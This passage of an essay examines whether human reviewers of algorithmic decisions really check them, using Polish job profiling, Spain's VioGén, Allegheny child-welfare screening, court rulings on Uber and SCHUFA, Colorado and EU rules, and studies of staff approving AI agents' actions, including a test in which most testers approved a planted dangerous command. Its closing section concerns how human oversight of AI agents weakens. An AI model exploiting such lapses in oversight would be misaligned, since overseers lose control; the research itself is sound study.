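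Counsellors could change a profile, which made them the main safeguard against a wrong one. In 2015 the labour ministry reported that they had changed 0.58% of profiles. The rate may have risen later, but it stayed below 4%. At 0.58%, a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 people would have changed only one or two profiles, so the fact that almost half of counsellors had changed at least one doesn't show that they often disagreed with the program.

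The rate was low partly because counsellors had to give written reasons for any change but could accept the profile without explanation. The program displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, also describes rules that made it difficult to change someone's category.

Counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Petra has even less time per file, but she doesn't have to interview anyone.

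Workload may have discouraged changes in another way. Some job centres saw people in profile III only twice a year, and one counsellor called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of them. Moving someone out of that profile would have given her more work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't list this among the causes of the low rate of changes, but it would also have lowered the rate.

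The official rate also misses some disagreement. The list of reasons why someone struggled to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought the real problem was. Counsellors sometimes used such choices to influence the resulting profile, in effect overruling the program without the system recording a change.

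### Partner violence in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms. Eticas also found that officers raised the level less often when they felt overworked, according to an extract in the AI Incident Database.

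Spain's Interior Ministry said the audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million assessments. That is a good reason to be cautious about the finding on overwork. But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the ministry had refused to let Eticas examine VioGén's databases, which could have provided better evidence. Professor López-Ossorio, who defends the system, didn't dispute that officers usually agree with it. He told ABC News that experienced officers tend to trust the tool and that it reduces bias in their judgments.

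Officers have made serious mistakes both by accepting a score and by changing one. Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, VioGén rated her "low risk", and the police accepted the result. Her husband later killed her (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). In an earlier case, VioGén also rated a woman "low risk", but officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated", the bottom level, without further inquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her properly, according to del Pozo Pérez (2023).

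The police now use a newer version, VioGén-2, which Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) dates to October 2024. The current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), took effect in mid-2025. They abolish the "not appreciated" level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. Officers may not lower the level, and may raise it only if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover. The Interior Ministry doesn't appear to have published an override rate for VioGén-2, so the 95% figure describes the old version.

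The new rule prevents officers from repeating the mistake in the court case, but it doesn't reduce the work that raising a level creates. Each level comes with compulsory protection measures. Officers must also reassess medium-risk cases within 30 days, high-risk cases within seven and extreme-risk cases within 72 hours. If the officers handling a case can't provide all the measures, they have to tell their superiors and record the problem. The number of cases under police supervision reached 101,962 in 2024, up 22.3% in a year, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. Raising a level therefore adds to a unit's work, which could explain why overworked officers did it less often.

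Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* recommends that officers justify every score in writing. In Poland, reviewers had to explain their decision only if they changed the score, so agreeing was easier. Requiring a justification either way would give officers less reason to prefer agreeing. But it would add writing to every case, and busy officers might paste in the same sentence each time.

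### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County introduced a program to help the call screeners on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The program uses records of welfare, criminal justice and health services to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, it labels the call a "mandatory" investigation. A screener can still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

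A technical fault made some scores too high or too low, for instance because the program read certain records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. The data ran to December 2017 and covered 11,802 referrals in which screeners saw a score and were free to decide. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant showing screeners false scores for children who might be in danger.

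The screeners did use the program. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They were also less likely to follow the score when it was wrong:

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---:|
| "Mandatory" label, all calls | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown only because of the fault | 57% |
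| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, other calls | about 30% |

The screeners did best when the score was too low. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have had the "mandatory" label whatever score appeared, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Among investigated calls with a score of 11–15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners were therefore probably right to investigate the calls with underestimated scores.

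They did less well when the score was too high. They still investigated 57% of the calls mistakenly labeled "mandatory." Some of those investigations may have been justified, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. Overestimates made little difference below the highest scores.

The screeners may not have known that anything was wrong with the program. They could have judged each case from the call and the records, and ended up closer to the correct score that way. Being able to judge cases like this is more useful than being able to spot technical faults, because it doesn't depend on the reviewer becoming suspicious.

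De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the result with county staff and identified several conditions that probably helped. The screeners could hear the caller, and they had time to look up the original records, which were correct even where the program had misread them. They had made the same decisions before without a score, and they were allowed to disagree with it. The program also didn't explain its scores, and an explanation might have discouraged them from checking the records. The study can't show how much each condition mattered, because they were all present together.

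In Poland and Spain, the official who reviewed the score had also entered much of the information behind it. If she misunderstood an answer in the interview, her review could easily repeat the mistake. For an Allegheny screener, the call was a separate source of information. Whether Petra has a separate source depends on whether her bank lets her phone applicants and see their documents, or shows her only what the program used.

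Allegheny's screening staff may become less experienced over time. The data end 17 months after the launch, when many screeners would still have remembered working without a score. Turnover would gradually replace them even if nothing else changed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of another child-welfare service, describes high turnover, poor training and caseloads that left most caseworkers too little time to do each assessment properly.

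### Why a low override rate isn't proof of rubber-stamping

Imagine two job centres where a program profiles 1,000 people each and counsellors change six of the profiles, close to Poland's rate. The program got eight profiles wrong at the first centre and 200 at the second, and all the counsellors' changes corrected mistakes. Both centres have an override rate of 0.6%, but the counsellors caught 75% of the mistakes at the first and 3% at the second.

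The override rate *R* depends on three things: the share of outputs that are wrong (*B*), the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change (*D*) and the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake (*F*):

*R* = *B* × *D* + (1 − *B*) × *F*

An agency can't work out *D* from *R* alone, but with an estimate of *B* it can set an upper limit, because *D* can't be greater than *R* ÷ *B*. If 10% of Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of the wrong ones, even if every change they made was right.

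It is hard to say how many Polish profiles were wrong, because the ministry tuned the formula to put a planned share of people in each profile and didn't test whether the profiles matched people's needs. The short interviews are better evidence that the review was superficial, since a counsellor with 20 seconds per question can't have considered many answers carefully.

López-Ossorio's defence could be right for VioGén. If the tool judges risk better than most officers do, they should usually agree with it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* calls the tool's performance reasonable, but reports that some officers rely on it blindly and that a series of "low risk" cases ended in homicide. Those deaths show that the tool can be badly wrong, but not how often, because even an accurate tool would miss some killings among hundreds of thousands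 of cases.

Reviewers can also override scores often without reviewing them carefully. The Spanish officers who lowered the woman's rating without further inquiries would have counted as active reviewers. Comparing how often reviewers change right and wrong outputs is more informative than the override rate. The difference was real but fairly modest in Allegheny, where screeners rejected 43% of the "mandatory" labels that appeared by mistake and less than 34% of the correct ones.

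### Green's argument against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues more generally against relying on reviewers. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a program, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

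Green's first objection is that most research suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Letting reviewers override an algorithm often doesn't help, because people are bad at judging when it is wrong. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

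According to Green, requiring "meaningful" review doesn't solve this. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies also adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials, yet they ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

The second objection is that oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if a score does change sentences, a judge's discretion won't correct its errors. He thinks an agency that trusts a tool only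 when staff often override it should improve the tool or stop using it. Oversight policies also let managers and suppliers shift blame to the official who reviews the score, much as blame was shifted to Vasquez after the Uber crash.

Green doesn't want to remove people and let the algorithms decide alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provides evidence that officials can oversee it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned outright. Otherwise, the case for an algorithm is stronger if it has passed rigorous tests and the decision needs little individual judgment. The agency tests how people work with it, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and continues to monitor them after the launch.
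2. The public or an elected body reviews the explanation and must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, with a vote by the city council.

### How well the argument fits the three cases

The Allegheny study is the best counterexample to Green's first objection, because its screeners were deciding actual child welfare cases. Green mentions the study only briefly, then cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. The study deserves more weight than that, although screeners still followed more than half of the false "mandatory" labels.

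A second reply is that reviewers often fail because of their working conditions, which an agency can change. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how caseworkers oversaw it. This reply fits the Polish evidence well, because counsellors had five minutes and had to defend every change, so their performance shows little about what people could do with half an hour and no such requirement. Green accepts that better design, such as having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, would probably help, but doubts that it would be enough.

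Defenders of oversight can also argue that even poor review can be worth having. A reviewer who catches one mistake in ten still helps someone, as long as she doesn't introduce more mistakes than she corrects. Green would answer that her presence may persuade an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Both could be true of the same system, so whether her review does more good than harm depends on what the agency would have done without her.

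The Polish case supports Green's second objection better than his first. Profile III offered almost no help, and even excellent counsellors could not have changed that. The ministry kept the algorithm secret until a court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. Under Green's procedure, the ministry would have had to justify the algorithm publicly before the first interview. Counsellors could change people's profiles but could not remove the algorithm, which the government finally withdrew after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on data protection grounds.

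Green's proposal is harder to apply in Spain because his procedure is designed for tools that an agency hasn't adopted yet. The court case does support his warning about harmful overrides, and publishing data on officers' decisions would help to settle the dispute with Eticas. But AlgorithmWatch reports that hardly anyone thinks things would be better without VioGén, so suspending it until the evidence was complete could put women in danger. It would be safer to keep using it while independent researchers studied how officers respond to its scores.

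Green's preliminary tests might also have produced the wrong result in Allegheny, because members of the public in an experiment would have lacked the screeners' experience and might have failed at a task that the screeners did fairly well. A test could instead be too optimistic, because a practitioner who reviews a few cases carefully in one session may not be as careful with a caseload like those in Poland. Monitoring after launch is therefore the more important part of Green's proposal when people have to do the job for years. An agency would need to repeat the checks as experienced staff leave.

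Petra's bank has no city council to approve its lending program, so only the first of Green's two stages could easily apply to it. Before relying on its reviewers, the bank could still test whether they notice wrong refusals. None of the 41 policies that Green examined required such a test.

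## Drivers in Amsterdam and recruiters in Colorado: proving that review was real

A company can say that a person reviewed a decision without keeping any record of what the reviewer read. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to accept such a statement from Uber. Colorado has since written rules that specify in advance what evidence employers need. An EU directive goes further and requires some companies to employ enough reviewers and not to punish them for doing their job.

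### Uber's Risk team in Kraków

Uber accused several drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. It told them the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers, backed by the British union ADCU, argued that software had in effect dismissed them, and that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such automated dismissals.

Uber replied that the software had only flagged possible fraud, and that one or more members of its Risk team in Kraków had then investigated each case by hand. But according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a driver after a warning and a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account permanently. It applied the standard that a company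 must make human monitoring of such decisions meaningful, not just a token act.

Uber lost this point because it couldn't prove what the staff in Kraków did, although a lower court had accepted its account of the same investigations in 2021. The judgment doesn't establish that the staff were careless, and they may have spent an hour on each driver. The conversation that the court looked for would have been useful to the review as well as evidence of it, because a reviewer who sees only the fraud signal and the data behind it has little chance of finding an innocent explanation.

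The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the closures so they could check its accuracy. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. A companion judgment the same day dealt with drivers' requests for data about how Uber matched them with passengers and set prices.

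In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. Uber again relied on trade secrets and said that human teams had reviewed the decisions. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* says that Uber should have disclosed the factors behind the decisions and their general weighting. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. Writing a page of notes about each driver at the time would have cost Uber much less.

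### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

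Otherwise the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation. The bank would have been unable to explain how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so because it had formally decided nothing. The judgment therefore means that a decision does not become human just because a lender's employee is involved after the score is produced.

In Amsterdam the missing evidence was about what the reviewers did, while in the SCHUFA case the evidence was about outcomes. The German court that referred the SCHUFA dispute had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. This suggests that the lender relies on the score, but like a low override rate, it doesn't show that nobody read the files. A lender could have diligent reviewers and still "draw strongly" on the score.

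This matters to Petra because she confirms most of the refusals she sees. Her bank runs the scoring program itself, so the facts differ from SCHUFA's, but an applicant could use the same reasoning against the bank. The bank would then want to show what Petra considered besides the score, and it would find it awkward to explain that she spends two minutes on each file.

### Colorado's presumption

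Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and lending (Byte Back, 2026). A reviewer with Petra's job in Denver would be covered, but most of the debate so far has been about hiring.

"Materially influences" is hard to prove from outside, since only the recruiter knows how much a score affected her. The state's Attorney General dealt with this in rules adopted on 19 November 2026, whose text Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes at length. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if two conditions hold:

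1. It produces something like a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person.
2. The employer reviews it before or during the decision.

So if a recruiter saw the score, the law assumes that the score mattered. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology);
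- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to conduct her own review;
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer's decision differed from the program's output also counts. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on the ranked list.

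The reference to time, which Article 26 of the AI Act lacks, is the most useful part for reviewers. A Colorado employer who gives a recruiter 30 seconds per candidate will struggle to show that she had the time reasonably necessary to review each one, and the quota itself would be evidence against the company.

However, the employer legally has to disprove influence, and most of the evidence on the list is about effort. A manager can spend an hour on an interview and still judge a hesitant answer more kindly because she knows the candidate scored 94. Her diary wouldn't show this automation bias. A record of her own judgment, made before she saw the score, would be stronger evidence.

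Counting disagreement as evidence is also risky. In the August draft, the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*. In the adopted rules, disagreement seems to have become one of the ways to rebut the presumption. An employer who wants a good record could encourage recruiters to reject the program's favourite now and then. As the Polish and Spanish cases showed, the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well people review, and a good candidate may lose the job because of an override made for the record.

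### Candidates nobody reads

When a program ranks job applicants, evidence that a recruiter carefully reviewed the top candidates doesn't show that anyone reviewed the rest. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, a program ranks them, and a recruiter spends ten minutes on each of the top 25. That takes her a little over four hours, and she can easily document it. Reading all 500 applications the same way would take 83 hours. The other 475 applicants are rejected without anyone looking at their applications.

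The August draft dealt with this directly by including outputs that restrict the options or screen what the decision-maker sees. Under any sensible reading of the adopted rules, too, the program has surely influenced those 475 rejections, unless the employer has some other reason for them.

An employer using a covered tool must send a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the explanation to describe the roles of both the program and any human reviewer. If the candidate asks for a person to reconsider the decision, the employer must confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review.

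In the example, if 19 of the 475 asked for reconsideration and each review took half an hour, the recruiter would need about nine and a half extra hours. That is far less than 83 hours, so an employer may sensibly prefer to accept that its program is covered and review applications on request. Under that approach, a good candidate who doesn't ask for reconsideration will stay rejected.

Employers may also be able to avoid this second review, because the law requires it only where it is "commercially reasonable". The employment law firm Littler's *Colorado amends its artificial intelligence law* suggests that an employer could reasonably object to setting up a parallel human process if doing so would make the technology not worth its cost. If that argument succeeds, the employers who save the most labour by automating would have the strongest case for not providing a human reviewer.

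### Other tests of meaningful review

The laws below all try to distinguish real review from a mere signature, but in different ways. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* gives the definition of review that applies when a rejected person in Colorado asks for it. California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sets out their three-part test in *A view from DC*.

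| Law | When the test matters | What makes the review real |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, first decision | The employer wants to show that a score didn't materially influence the decision | Independent look at other substantial information, with enough time, authority and expertise |
| Colorado, review on request | A person challenges an adverse outcome | Trained reviewer with authority to change the decision, who considers primary evidence, understands the output's limits and doesn't default to it |
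| California | The business wants to show that the technology didn't replace human decision-making | Reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |
| UK | The organisation wants to show that a decision wasn't solely automated | "Meaningful human involvement", taking into account how far profiling produced the decision |

Only the first of these tests mentions the reviewer's time. A recruiter who can't interpret a score or isn't allowed to ignore it would fail California's test, but the test doesn't make clear whether a one-minute look counts as "analysis".

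The UK test comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which uses the word "meaningful" and lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't qualify. The Act also now lets British organisations leave most decisions that don't involve especially sensitive data to software alone, if they tell people, let them respond and provide a person on request. They therefore have less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed every case. But if a British bank does keep someone like Petra, the Act gives it little guidance on how long she should spend on a file.

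The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on human intervention is more practical, because it addresses how workload and time pressure can reduce a review to a formality. An inspector who follows it would have reason to look at quotas and rosters as well as the reviewer's job description. Guidance doesn't bind a court as a statute does, but it may well influence what the court expects a company to have considered. If Uber had had such guidance when it designed the Risk team, it would at least have known to record how many drivers each investigator handled.

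### Staffing and dismissal in the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Most of the directive protects drivers and couriers, but Article 10 also protects the people who review decisions about them. It has four parts that bear on review work:

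- Platforms must have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects.
- The people who do this must have the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override the software.
- Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing so.
- A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

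The last part addresses what happened to the Uber drivers. It sets no standard for how carefully the person must decide, so a platform could still perform another symbolic act, but the platform would also have to explain how its staffing was sufficient.

The duty on human resources goes beyond the AI Act, which covers each reviewer's abilities but not the number of reviewers. Under Article 10, a regulator could object to the headcount if a platform were as short of reviewers as U.S. Bank was. Article 10 sets no number for "sufficient", so the regulator would need figures such as cases per reviewer, time per case and the size of any backlog. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. These evaluations should give outsiders a regular chance to ask for those figures.

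The protection from dismissal is rarer still. It should make reviewers less afraid to override the software, but only if they can prove why they were punished, which is likely to be its weakest point. For example, one reviewer at a delivery platform might close 20 cases an hour and almost always agree with the software, while another might phone the couriers, reinstate several and close only eight cases an hour. If the platform dismisses the second reviewer for low output, it can claim that her overrides were not the reason.

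She could answer that her pace was part of exercising her function. A court might agree, but she would have a much better case if the platform had enough staff for everyone to work at her speed. The dismissal rule therefore depends on the staffing rule. It may also do little for reviewers on short contracts, which an employer can decline to renew.

None of this helps Petra, whose bank isn't a platform, and it doesn't yet help most platform reviewers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. (Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, without Lithuania.) Around ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria,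 Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

Other countries are at different stages of implementing the Platform Work Directive. The Czech government has drafted a law whose main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for one. Unions fear that some governments will weaken existing labour law as they implement the directive, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

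Poland, where Uber's Risk team worked, also missed the deadline. Until a country passes its own law, a reviewer there generally can't rely on a directive against a private employer. Having reviewers and drivers in different countries, as in the Uber case, complicates this further. A Dutch rule might guarantee a driver a human decision, but it is less clear that it would protect a reviewer in Kraków from a Polish employer.

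### Whether proof improves the job

Employers have mostly measured recruiters' speed. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how she had decided on a candidate. A duty to prove that a recruiter had enough time gives her an argument against a higher quota and gives her manager a reason to listen. It could also make the work less frustrating, because a recruiter who has to consider other evidence must be given that evidence. According to former employees, the doctors who signed Cigna's refusals did so without the patients' files, so they could not have met Colorado's test.

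Records can also protect the reviewer. If Petra writes down that a payslip contradicts the program's figure for income, her manager will find it harder to call her careless if the borrower later defaults. But records can also shift responsibility onto the reviewer. In the Colorado hiring example, the hiring manager has to provide evidence of her own review, although someone else may have chosen the software and the number of candidates. If her notes are poor because she had 60 interviews that week, her employer might blame the notes rather than the workload.

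If Petra spends 30 seconds writing a reason for each of her 200 daily decisions, the writing takes 100 minutes a day and cuts her reading time from 126 seconds per file to 96. To restore the 126 seconds, the bank would have to lower her quota to about 161 files. If it keeps the quota at 200, she will review each file less carefully because she has to spend part of her time proving that she reviewed it carefully.

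The US Chamber of Commerce has raised a version of this objection. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on its behalf that some of Colorado's requirements were unworkable and that the state had published no analysis of their cost. The Chamber has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but it is right that a cost estimate would help. An estimate of reviewers' hours would have shown whether employers could comply without hiring anyone.

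Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment to the Attorney General appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, proposed that employers record what human reviewers considered. That would be better evidence than a ticked box, and it would show a rejected candidate what to challenge. How much paperwork it adds depends on how the record is made. Software can log which documents a recruiter opened and for how long without taking any of her time, but writing reasons takes longer. A sensible employer might log every case automatically and ask for a few sentences only when the decision is close or when the reviewer rejects someone the program recommended.

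That last option would repeat Poland's mistake if it applied only to disagreements, because agreeing would then be easier. Requiring reasons for a random share of agreements would take less work than requiring them for all, and would remove some of the bias toward agreeing.

Automatic logs can show that a recruiter had time to review a file, but not that she used it. If she knows the file has to stay open for five minutes, she can open it and do something else, like the TikTok moderator who kept refreshing an empty queue. The monitoring might also make a stressful job worse. Employers would learn more by checking whether reviewers notice known mistakes, but Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence covers the conditions and independence of the review, not how many errors the reviewer catches.

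How much changes in practice will depend on who can demand proof that the review was real. The Uber drivers took their case to court themselves, with a union's support, and won penalty payments. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation. Employers must keep records for at least three years, but most may never have to show them to anyone.

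Enforcement is also on hold. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier law, and in April 2026 a federal court granted a joint request from xAI and the state to suspend enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Staney reports that the suspension will last until two weeks after the judge's decision. The rules still had formal steps to complete in early December, though they are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Staney advises employers not to wait. An employer who takes that advice could measure how long its recruiters spend on each candidate now, then see whether that time rises once records are being kept for a regulator.

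## Office workers supervising AI agents

An AI agent's work is harder to review than a score because the agent takes many steps to reach a result. Suppose the bank gives Petra an agent to prepare her loan files. It searches the bank's records, emails the applicant for a missing payslip and drafts a recommendation. She may have to approve some steps as the agent works, read the draft at the end, or do both, while three other agents work on other files.

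Most people who supervise agents do so to finish some other job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that such a person is both a user, who wants the task done, and an overseer, who may have to stop it. An employee with a deadline has a reason to click "approve" that a separate reviewer wouldn't have.

### How much there is to read

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on its own staff. By August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for four groups:

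| Group | Hours needed to read a week's output |
|---|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, which limits how much of the agents' work a supervisor can review. Nobody needs to read every line, but the supervisor has to decide what to skip, and the agents' output gives little help with that. One engineer said agents raise minor and serious problems with the same urgency, like children who are as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger.

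The time people spend managing agents is harder to estimate. Anthropic calls this "meta-work", which includes writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. Because the figure is a share of sessions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, it doesn't show what share of their working hours employees spend on meta-work.

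Agents also spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person, which Anthropic takes as a sign that human attention is the bottleneck. Neely objects that this figure includes time after the person has gone home for the night. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than most companies do, so a bank's staff may not have the same experience.

### When the law requires supervision

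The AI Act's oversight duties do not depend on whether a system is an agent. Once they start to apply, they will generally cover an agent that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates, just as they will cover a simpler program that does the same. Article 22 of the GDPR already covers significant decisions that an agent makes alone.

Laws requiring human review don't cover most office work with agents, such as writing code, summarising reports or booking travel. If an employee has to approve an agent's actions in this work, the requirement comes from company policy or the software's default settings. The company can usually drop the requirement without breaking an oversight law, though it remains responsible for things like data security. Nearly all the evidence on supervising agents comes from this kind of work, especially programming.

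The same agent can do some work that legally requires human oversight and some that doesn't. Petra's agent requires it when recommending that a loan be refused, but not when tidying her calendar. Even for the loan, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every step, so the bank would have to decide which steps need Petra's approval.

### Clicking "approve"

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default for permission to run commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the low override rate in Poland, this approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading the requests, because most of the commands were probably safe.

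Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with commands known to be dangerous. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

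Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of decline "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It resembles alert fatigue among hospital staff. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline also reflects differences between people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful.

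Anthropic found that, in real use, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a type of command. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A rejected plan may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about each of many small requests.

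### The "brain fry" survey

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about "AI brain fry", which they defined as mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. These workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches.

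Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that using tools that needed continuous monitoring was the most mentally taxing way to use AI. Among workers with ‘brain fry’, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

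The survey can't show that supervising AI exhausts people until they quit. The figures of 34% and 25% compare people with and without brain fry, not people with heavy and light oversight duties, and someone can get brain fry from drafting documents with a chatbot all afternoon. BCG also surveyed people only once and asked whether they intended to leave, so it doesn't know who left.

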